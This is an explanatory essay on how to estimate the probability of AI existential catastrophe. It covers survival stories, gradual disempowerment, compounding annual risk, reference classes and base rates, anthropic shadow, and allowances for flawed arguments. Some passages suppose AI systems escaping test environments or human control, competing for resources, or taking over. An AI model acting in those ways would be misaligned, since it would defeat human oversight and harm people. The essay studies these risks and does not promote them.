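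| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Every country gains by continuing, and the ban must last | 20% | 72% |
| Alignment: the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | People and AI systems may compete for resources and control | 50% | 36% |
| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Safeguards must be nearly perfect for a very long time | 40% | 21.6% |

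Small disagreements about each story produce large ones about the total. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance gets 6.25%. With 90% for each, the chance of destruction is 1 in 10,000, and with 10% for each it is about 66%. A pessimist who is unsure, and puts each story somewhere between 5% and 25%, should end up between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75^4 is about 0.32.)

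Cappelen and colleagues think a reasonable person should put the total risk at 5% or more. Suppose the two kinds of plateau together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment or oversight must then work in at least 75% of the remaining cases. An optimist must therefore say which story they are relying on, where they might otherwise only criticize stories of disaster. But the method still uses a chain of conditional probabilities, so it is open to all the errors that come from multiplying stages.

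Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, doubts that the four stories cover every way humanity could survive. His possible counterexample is a future in which AI development hasn't plateaued and there are many superhuman systems, most with goals that conflict with ours and none under human control. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over would face opposition from the others.

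Someone can close the gap by stretching "oversight" to include rival AI systems, as Cappelen and colleagues had done, or by adding a fifth story called "any other way of surviving". Dung replies that a list can logically cover every case without helping anyone estimate probabilities. If a forecaster gave oversight 40% while picturing inspectors and off switches, that 40% doesn't include rival systems, however broad the definition is. And nobody can estimate the chance of "any other way" without some idea of what it contains. A catch-all branch in a fault tree has the same weakness, except that the missing branches here are ways of surviving.

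Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because the forecaster will have missed some ways to survive, and that stories of destruction give a lower bound, because the forecaster will also have missed some ways to fail. He recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their estimate to a host's guess about whether a friend will come to a party. The host lists the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because hosts have learned these reasons from many past parties, while nobody has seen a civilisation go through the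 arrival of extremely powerful AI.

To measure how much the missing stories matter, let q be the chance that one of them saves humanity if all four listed stories fail. The true risk is then the calculated risk multiplied by 1 − q. If rival AI systems holding one another in check have a 20% chance of working after everything else has failed, the alignment fan's 21.6% falls to about 17%. Halving the risk would require q to be 50%.

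The figure is an upper bound only if the estimates for the listed stories are not too high. The students who saw a car diagram with branches removed assigned most of the missing cases to the remaining branches. A forecaster with a short list of survival stories may do the same, which would partly cancel the error that Dung describes.

It is also unclear whether rivalry between AI systems is good for people. Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model in which any one superintelligent system has, say, a 30% chance of having acceptable goals. If only one system exists, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30% of them are friendly, and if they all bargain peacefully, the friendly ones secure about 30% of the world's resources and humanity survives. But the systems may fight, the hostile ones may be able to destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and friendly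 systems may be weaker because making them friendly makes them somewhat less capable.

A survival story is more useful when it is detailed enough to criticize. *Success without dignity* tries to describe, from beginning to end, how the world might avoid catastrophe without much care or competence, starting with the first AI systems that are about as capable as people and still safe. Its author concedes that critics will easily name ways it could fail. Critics can then argue about how likely those failures are, which they can't do with a general expectation that people will work something out.

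### Steps that each look acceptable

Some paths end in catastrophe even though no one would expect disaster at any single step. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. She contrasts these with decisive risks, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe.

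Her example takes place in 2040. Fake news reports and recordings have made people distrust almost everything they see, and criminals break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem is serious, but none threatens humanity's survival. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't restore order because nobody believes what they say. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others.

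Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh answers this objection by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic reached every continent, and economies and supply chains largely recovered. A scenario in which collapse is existential must also include a reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

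In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose power permanently without a crisis. They say that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so companies have to offer what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

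If AI systems do the work, generate the company profits that supply most tax revenue, and staff the security forces, governments will no longer depend on their citizens for these things. Voting may continue, but politicians will have less to lose by ignoring voters. People might remain rich while losing influence over the economy. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

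Each decision along the way can be sensible for the person who makes it. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase loses customers to one that doesn't. If institutions hand over 5% of the remaining human decisions each year, people will make only about 21% of them after 30 years, though the change is never large in any single year. Fixes can also move the problem elsewhere. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue.

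Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different routes, because their laws and institutions differ. A worldwide and permanent loss of control would then have to happen in several different societies.

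The charge is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that AI could help a state predict and prevent protests, and that countries that hold back would fall behind those that don't. The history of resistance doesn't settle the matter either. The loom breakers had little lasting success, and Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of worker unrest that led to a permanent ban on automation in a field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Jedlička's objection holds as long as resistance changes the path, which it probably would. The change might be for the worse, since he also expects that supporters and opponents of AI could form hostile political blocs.

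The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works because an employer needs the workers, and a tax revolt works because a government needs the money. People have a good chance of changing course if they object while institutions still need them, but if they wait until the harm is obvious, they may have nothing left to withhold. An analyst judging this path should therefore ask when the harm would become obvious and how much power people would still have by then.

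It also helps to measure each step from a fixed starting point rather than from the year before. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. A government could decide now what share would be too high, before it gets used to a higher one.

### One per cent a year

Risk can also add up over time even if no damage accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of catastrophe in that time is about 39%. The table gives the total chance for other yearly risks and periods.

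| Yearly risk | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

Cappelen and colleagues use this reasoning against oversight. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as an inspector or an off switch, and their time frame is thousands of years. Keeping the total risk below 5% over 2,000 years would require an average yearly risk below about 1 in 39,000. They expect AI to help with safety too, but think that new abilities will sometimes arrive before anyone has learned to control them. They think enough of these dangerous periods would make disaster likely.

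The table assumes that the risk stays the same and that the years are independent. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the total never exceeds 10%. The total is also lower if the risk in every year depends on a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is harmless or carries a risk of 2% a year. The first year's risk is still 1%, but the risk over 50 years is about 32%, compared with 39% if the years were independent. People who multiply out a yearly figure should explain why they expect the danger to continue, and those who find 1% a year acceptable should say when they expect it to fall.

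### Experiments on growth, accumulation and luck

Several experiments suggest that people judge exponential growth badly even when they have all the numbers. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people a few values of an exponentially growing series and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later value. In one series, a pollution index was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index would reach about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Teaching them about exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

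People in these experiments seemed to notice that the series was multiplying, but they used far too small a multiplier. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people typically extrapolated as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true value. Someone using exactly a fifth would expect the pollution index to grow by 22% a year and reach about 400. Showing people more data points did not improve their answers.

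People also seem to misjudge exponential growth while living through it. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) reports a study in which people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, during a week in March when cases were rising fast. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

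Presenting the figures differently can help people estimate growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), participants underestimated growth most on ordinary graphs and came close to the right answer on logarithmic ones, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people did considerably better with decreasing series. Doubling times also make the arithmetic easier. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* gives the example of a country with 974 infected people, where the number grows by 9% a day, which means it doubles every eight days. Reaching a million takes about ten doublings, or 80 days, which most people can work out from the doubling time but not from the daily percentage.

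People also make mistakes about stocks, which are amounts that build up, and the flows that add to or drain them. Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman (2009) gave graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Nearly all could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, and only about three in ten when it was emptiest. The store is fullest when departures begin to exceed arrivals, but many students looked for a peak in one of the lines. Dutt and Gonzalez explain in *Reducing the Linear Perception of Nonlinearity* that people make the same mistake with bank balances and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, assuming that the total has the same shape as the inflow.

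A regulator could mistake slower adoption of AI for a retreat from it. Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies put 100 AI systems in charge of important decisions one year, 80 the next and 60 the year after, and retire 10 a year. The number of systems in charge would still rise by 210 over the three years. If each system carries its own small risk, the total risk would still be growing.

Near misses can also mislead people by making them more willing to take a known risk. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had people take charge of an imaginary Mars rover and decide whether to drive on. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe storm, and a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving meant a 38% chance of losing the rover. Some participants learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of them chose to drive, compared with 13% of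 those who had no such information.

Safe journeys can be evidence that storms are less dangerous than the forecast implies, and base rates determine how strong that evidence is. But the people who drove on still put the risk of failure at 40%, so they had only become more comfortable with it. A company could react the same way if its AI system escapes a test environment and does no harm.

None of these experiments tested judgments about global catastrophe, and the errors can make danger look larger as well as smaller. People who underestimate the growth of AI's abilities may also underestimate how quickly safety research or defences against attack could grow. It is better to calculate on paper where a process leads before asking whether the result feels likely.

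### Worry that is already due

Feelings about AI often lag behind beliefs. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* summarises a case from Carlsmith's essay on predictable updating. Someone accepts the arguments for AI risk and may even have changed career because of them. When a model such as GPT-4 comes out, they become more worried, even though it is no more capable than they had expected.

If they could have predicted that reaction, something was wrong with their earlier estimate. A consistent person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by 2060 a 5% chance. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that by 2032 AI systems will have visibly tried to escape human control in ordinary use. If they have, she expects to raise her estimate to 20%, and if they haven't,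 to lower it to 2%. The average is 11%, so on her own assumptions her estimate today should be more than twice what it is. It shouldn't be the full 20%, because the warning may never come.

By the same rule, someone who puts the risk at 1% can't consistently think there is more than a 2% chance that they will later reasonably put it at 50%. People who call the risk negligible but say they would panic if they saw an AI system copy itself across the internet should check whether they think that event is unlikely enough to fit their low estimate.

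The argument applies only to changes of mind that the forecaster would consider justified. If she expects vivid news stories to frighten her in 2032, her fear may rise without giving her a good reason to raise her probability, and she should plan to resist the fear instead of adopting it early. Her two future estimates must also be for the same question as today's, with the same deadline and policy assumptions. A visible scare might lead governments to impose strict controls, and she has to allow for that when she chooses the 20%.

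The rule also requires her to lower her estimate if 2032 arrives without the warning signs. Someone who expects to go up to 20% after bad news and to stay at 5% after good news should already be at 12.5%. The arithmetic shows that her numbers conflict, but not which one to change. She might raise today's 5%, or decide that the warning signs are less likely than she thought, or that they would justify less alarm than she had imagined.

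## Choosing and using base rates

A forecaster's estimates can be consistent with one another and still be far from the truth. A base rate offers a check that doesn't depend on how the forecaster imagines events unfolding.

### How the outside view earned trust

Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making. He recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the team first expected to need about two years. He then asked Seymour, a colleague and curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Seymour estimated that 40% had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, according to an account in McKinsey Quarterly. The work went on for eight years, a commenter notes under *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. Seymour's estimate from similar teams was much better than the team's first estimate, though nobody had learned anything new about the project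 in between.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) reports that people's forecasts become significantly more accurate when someone asks them simple questions that require an outside view.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The planner collects finished projects of the same type, calculates how far each one exceeded its forecast cost, and compares the new project with that distribution. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives figures for railways. Investors who will accept a 50% risk of an overrun should add 40% to the planners' estimate, which is £1.6 billion on a £4 billion line. To cut the risk to 10%, they should add £2.7 billion.

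The method needs credible data on enough similar projects, as *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) stresses. Railway planners have such data. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that even with such data, the outside view may miss unprecedented extreme outcomes. A global catastrophe caused by a new technology would be such an outcome, so success with railway budgets is only weak evidence that base rates will work for AI.

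### Reference classes for AI

Every event belongs to many reference classes. When people were asking in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever left it. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still class a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss his example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that no class is ever clearly the correct one, but think this is a bigger problem for some forecasts than for others. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% if it were based on a different set of past accidents. For extinction caused by AI, they see no useful class, so the choice of class rests on intuition.

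The classes people have proposed give very different answers.

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Estimate for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Human extinction | 0.005% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | Human extinction | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Extinction of another species | 6.7% |
| Wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 | Death of a tenth of humanity | About 10% |
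| Predictions of doom | The prediction comes true | None so far |

The figures for known threats, inventions and species are weighted averages from Freitas-Groff. For wars, famines and epidemics, the figure comes from *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. Events ten times as deadly seem to be about ten times as rare, so the chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity would be 0.2% a year.

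The estimate for species depends heavily on which species are in the class. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out shortly after humans reached them, so the rate is 50% if the class contains only humans. Freitas-Groff also averaged over all eight living species of great ape and got about 6%, since he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all 450 primate species gives 0.1%. He quotes Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

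The reason the animals died out also matters. Steinhardt explains that predators rarely exterminate their prey, because prey evolve defences and predator numbers collapse when prey become scarce. Humans avoided that collapse by eating many kinds of food. An AI wouldn't starve without people either, though it might need them for a long time to run power stations and chip factories.

Some people prefer to compare the arrival of AI to meetings between human societies, such as the European colonisation of the Americas. Steinhardt notes that disease caused most of the deaths there, and an AI would not bring new diseases just by arriving. Many American peoples survived but lost most of their land, so these cases are better evidence about losing power than about extinction. Freitas-Groff estimated the two outcomes separately, and put the chance that AI will control the resources people now hold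 at 5% to 60%, much higher than most of his figures for extinction.

Predictions of doom have often been wrong. Reason magazine recalls that S. Dillon Ripley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75% of living animal species to be extinct by 2000. The geologist Colin Campbell predicted in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022 and that the consequences might include human extinction. The magazine concludes that people should be skeptical of fears about AI.

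*Memetic Judo #1* replies that the sample suffers from survivorship bias, because humanity can go extinct only once and nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. That is true of extinction, but plenty of people would have been around to record the loss of most animal species, so the failure of forecasts of that loss counts against the methods behind them. The reply goes too far even for extinction, because if predictions of extinction were usually right, humanity probably wouldn't have lasted long enough to hear so many of them.

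A better objection is that the class mixes forecasts based on scripture, trend lines and laboratory measurements. Someone deciding whether to believe a new forecast should compare it with the much shorter list of earlier forecasts that rested on similar evidence.

### Many methods under one name

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks the outside view works best when there are many past cases. He therefore thinks people have it backwards when they argue that forecasters must rely on it because nobody has seen AI overtake humanity. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he lists things he has heard people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class. One well-known model of when advanced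 AI will arrive appears on both this list and his list of inside views.

Kokotajlo worries that the other methods gain credibility by association with reference classes. A person who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" might have a dataset or only a feeling that the idea is weird, and listeners can't tell which. He wants people to drop the phrase and name the method they used. One reader replied that the distinction between inside and outside views is still useful, because some arguments look for mechanisms and others look for patterns, as long as nobody assumes that patterns are more scientific.

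Freitas-Groff recommends starting from base rates, as the best forecasters typically do, though he knows that an argument can turn into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a class that suits it. Intuition is little help with very small probabilities, and the frequencies of roughly similar events can at least bring an estimate into the right range. Comparing classes also shows what a person has to believe to reach a given answer. For example, someone with a high estimate is probably using what humans did to other animals as a reference class.

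His estimates for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The arithmetic mean over his classes is about 4%, and the geometric mean is about 0.03%. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one class is right and the analyst doesn't know which, while the geometric mean makes sense if the classes are rough measurements of the same quantity. The range is too wide to decide policy, but anyone whose estimate falls far outside it, such as 90% or one in a billion, needs a strong argument from the details of the case.

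### Events that have never happened

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the risk from technology should start at zero. But an estimate that starts at exactly zero can never rise, however strong the evidence, because updating multiplies the starting estimate, and any multiple of zero is zero. A new car model has no recorded brake failures on the day it goes on sale, but its brakes can still fail.

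The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. If an event has happened s times in n trials, its chance on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession is correct if every possible rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the first trial. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The 80 years from 1946 to 2025 passed without a nuclear war between states, so the rule gives a chance of 1/82, or about 1.2%, for the next year.

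The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on an event's yearly chance instead of a best guess. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 80 years without the event, the bound is 3/80, or about 3.8% a year. If the risk had been higher than that every year, the chance of 80 years without the event would have been less than 5%.

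Both rules assume that the risk is the same every year. Laplace's also depends on its starting assumption, which implies a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year, before there is any record. Freitas-Groff uses a version that gives more initial weight to rates near 0 and 100%. After n years without the event, his version gives an annual risk of 0.5/(n + 1), which is about 0.6% for nuclear war, half of Laplace's figure.

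Counting decades instead of years makes little difference. Eight decades without a nuclear war give the next decade a 1 in 10 chance of one, while the yearly count gives about 11%. Other choices matter more:

- *The starting date.* A count that begins in 1945 includes the one year in which a state did use nuclear weapons in war. One event in 81 years gives 2/83, or 2.4%, twice the earlier figure.
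- *The thing at risk.* Suppose there was one pair of hostile nuclear powers for the first 40 years and four pairs for the next 40. That makes 200 pair-years, and a risk of 1/202 for each pair. With four pairs, the total is about 2% a year.
- *The size of the groups.* If 80 threatening inventions have come and gone without causing extinction, Freitas-Groff's formula gives the next one a 0.6% chance. If the analyst sorts them into seven categories, the next category gets 6.3%. These are close to the two ends of his range for inventions.

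For AI, the estimated risk can depend almost entirely on the starting date. The field got its name at a workshop in 1956, and 70 years without a global catastrophe caused by AI give a yearly risk of 1/72, or 1.4%. Someone who thinks the danger began with the release of ChatGPT four years ago gets 1/6, or 17%. The estimate also depends on which failed predictions of doom are counted. Counting 100 gives the next one about a 1% chance of coming true, while counting only 10 serious ones gives it 8%.

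Analysts can also lower a base rate by adding cases that were never likely to count. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues studied forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. For the forecasts made in 1988, they chose 21 plausible candidates. Three (India, Pakistan and North Korea) tested weapons within 25 years, a rate of 14%. Including all 200 or so countries would have lowered the rate to 1.5%, but an analyst can learn very little about Pakistan from Iceland's record. Comparing AI with every earlier invention lowers the base rate in the same way, because it includes many inventions that were never likely to cause a catastrophe.

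### What survivors can learn from surviving

People can find past railway accidents in historical records, but they could never find a past human extinction there. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers happen.

In their main example, each period of history brings a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Among 1,000 such planets, eruptions would strike 500 and leave survivors on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets where someone can study the past, and only 50 of them, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate people on those planets would find.

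Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic behind the anthropic shadow but rejects the conclusion that we should raise our estimate of how often eruptions happen. Planets with frequent eruptions rarely have survivors, so being alive is evidence that eruptions are rare. He shows that this evidence lowers the estimate by as much as the shadow raises it.

Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among survivors, this record is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The geologists would have reached the same figure by counting eruptions and ignoring survival.

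*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at their own head, pulls the trigger and lives. A player who plans to keep the same gun for a second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for a player who plans to switch. The survivor therefore has a reason to keep the gun, which they would not have if surviving were no evidence of which gun they had picked.

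Defenders of the shadow can insist that nobody should ever treat their own existence as evidence, but then they must accept that the player should be willing to switch. Or they can assume that there are many inhabited planets and compare humanity only with observers at the same point in their history. This produces a shadow, but according to the post, the choice of comparison group is arbitrary.

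Survivorship is a problem when somebody picks the survivors afterwards. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence. A list of technologies that people still use is like the group of centenarians, because the most dangerous technologies may have been abandoned or banned.

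### The bound on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the reasoning behind the rule of three to the human past. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The rule of three's 5% threshold would put the upper bound on μ at about 1 in 67,000 a year.

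Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used other thresholds. If the natural extinction risk were 1 in 87,000 per year, humanity would have had a 10% chance of lasting this long, so they think the risk is probably lower. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million, so they are almost certain that the risk is below that. Using the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives a bound of 1 in 870,000, though a genus can survive while species within it die out, as the Neanderthals did.

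Other evidence is consistent with these bounds. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether survivorship bias could have distorted the bounds. When they modelled the appearance of scientific observers as a single chance event, the bounds rose by less than a factor of two, however unlikely that event was. The bounds failed only if observers took close to 200,000 years to appear, with practically no chance of appearing sooner. Thomas thinks the survival record needs no such correction, so the bounds hold on his view too.

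The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over those 200,000 years. People lived through nearly all of that time without nuclear weapons or AI, so applying the bound to either would be like judging the danger of a first parachute jump from 40 safe years on the ground. To illustrate the difference, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, his estimate implies an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious bound.

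The bound is still useful for natural risks that technology affects. Someone who claims that natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as the bound allows.

### Combining a base rate with the evidence

Once analysts have a base rate, they can adjust it for what is distinctive about the case. The calculation is easiest with odds:

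new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the danger is real ÷ how likely it is if not).

Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. The analyst then finds evidence that is twenty times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The new odds are 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. Someone who forgot the base rate might hear "twenty times as likely" and answer 95%, and someone who used only the base rate would stay at 0.1%.

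The same evidence leads to very different probabilities depending on the reference class. It would raise the probability from 0.005% to 0.1% for known extinction threats, from 3.9% to about 45% for inventions, and from 6.7% to about 59% for newly capable species. Analysts who can't decide between classes should do the calculation for each and show all the answers.

The usual mistake is to count the same evidence twice. A forecaster might choose the class of newly capable species because AI could become more intelligent than people and compete with them for resources. That class gives an estimate of 6.7%. If the forecaster then multiplies the odds by twenty for the same reason, the estimate rises to 59% without any new evidence. The same mistake can also lower an estimate, as when a forecaster compares AI with past inventions because engineers test and repair what they build, and then reduces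 the estimate because engineers will test and repair AI.

To avoid this, an analyst can list the features that put the case in the class and adjust only for how it differs from a typical member. A railway planner may add money for unusually difficult ground, but not for planners' optimism, because the overruns on past projects already reflect it. In the species comparison, one difference is that people design AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans developed, which is a reason to lower the estimate. But an AI might improve itself far faster than any species evolves, which is a reason to raise it. Freitas-Groff considers both and has no strong view on which matters more, though he leans towards thinking the species figures are too low.

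## Very small probabilities and the chance that the analysis is wrong

Safety studies sometimes put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. No record of past cases is long enough to confirm a number that small, and the people who calculate such numbers make mistakes far more often than one time in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a study of this kind gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

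P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a study calculates the risk of a disaster as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying the reader's two figures gives a risk of one in a million from a flawed argument. Adding the risk of about one in a billion from a sound argument brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's figure. If the disaster then happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

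The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. If the study had calculated a risk of 10%, the same allowance for error would leave it at about 10%. The correction lowers estimates near 100%. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but they think there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. They should put the overall risk at about 81%.

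### How often arguments fail

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The physicist Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay warms it. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A calculation error destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

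If slips in calculation are independent of the rest, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

With 99.9% for the theory and 99% for each of the others, there is a 2% chance that something is wrong.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how common such errors are. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time when they give a drug. Neither figure applies directly to a physics report that several teams have checked, but they make it hard to believe that any long argument has less than a one-in-a-million chance of error.

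Ord and colleagues accept that the argument about error might itself be wrong. They suppose a 90% chance that readers should take a study's figure of one in a billion at face value after all. The estimate would then be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the study's figure.

### Burning the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the first atomic bomb, asked whether its heat could start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen in the air. If each reaction released enough energy to start more, fusion would spread through the air around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this was impossible, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation the following year. They found that at any temperature the air would lose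 energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures the bombs of the time could not produce. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was weak.

When a calculation concludes that a disaster is impossible, the first term of the formula is zero and all the risk comes from the second, which covers the possibility that the calculation is wrong. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, set a limit of about three in a million on the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the air, according to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959. If there was a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw in the argument that this was impossible, the chance of ignition given such a flaw had to be below 3 in 10,000 to stay within Compton's limit.

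There was a good case that the physicists were unlikely to have made a catastrophic mistake when they calculated that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the air. A small mistake about how readily nitrogen fuses would only have narrowed the safety margin, so a catastrophic one had to be large and in the dangerous direction. On the other hand, Castle Bravo's designers worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first bomb, and they overlooked a reaction that supplied most of the explosion's energy. The air didn't ignite in 1945, but this doesn't show that the physicists had the probability right, since it almost certainly wouldn't have ignited even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

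### Particle colliders

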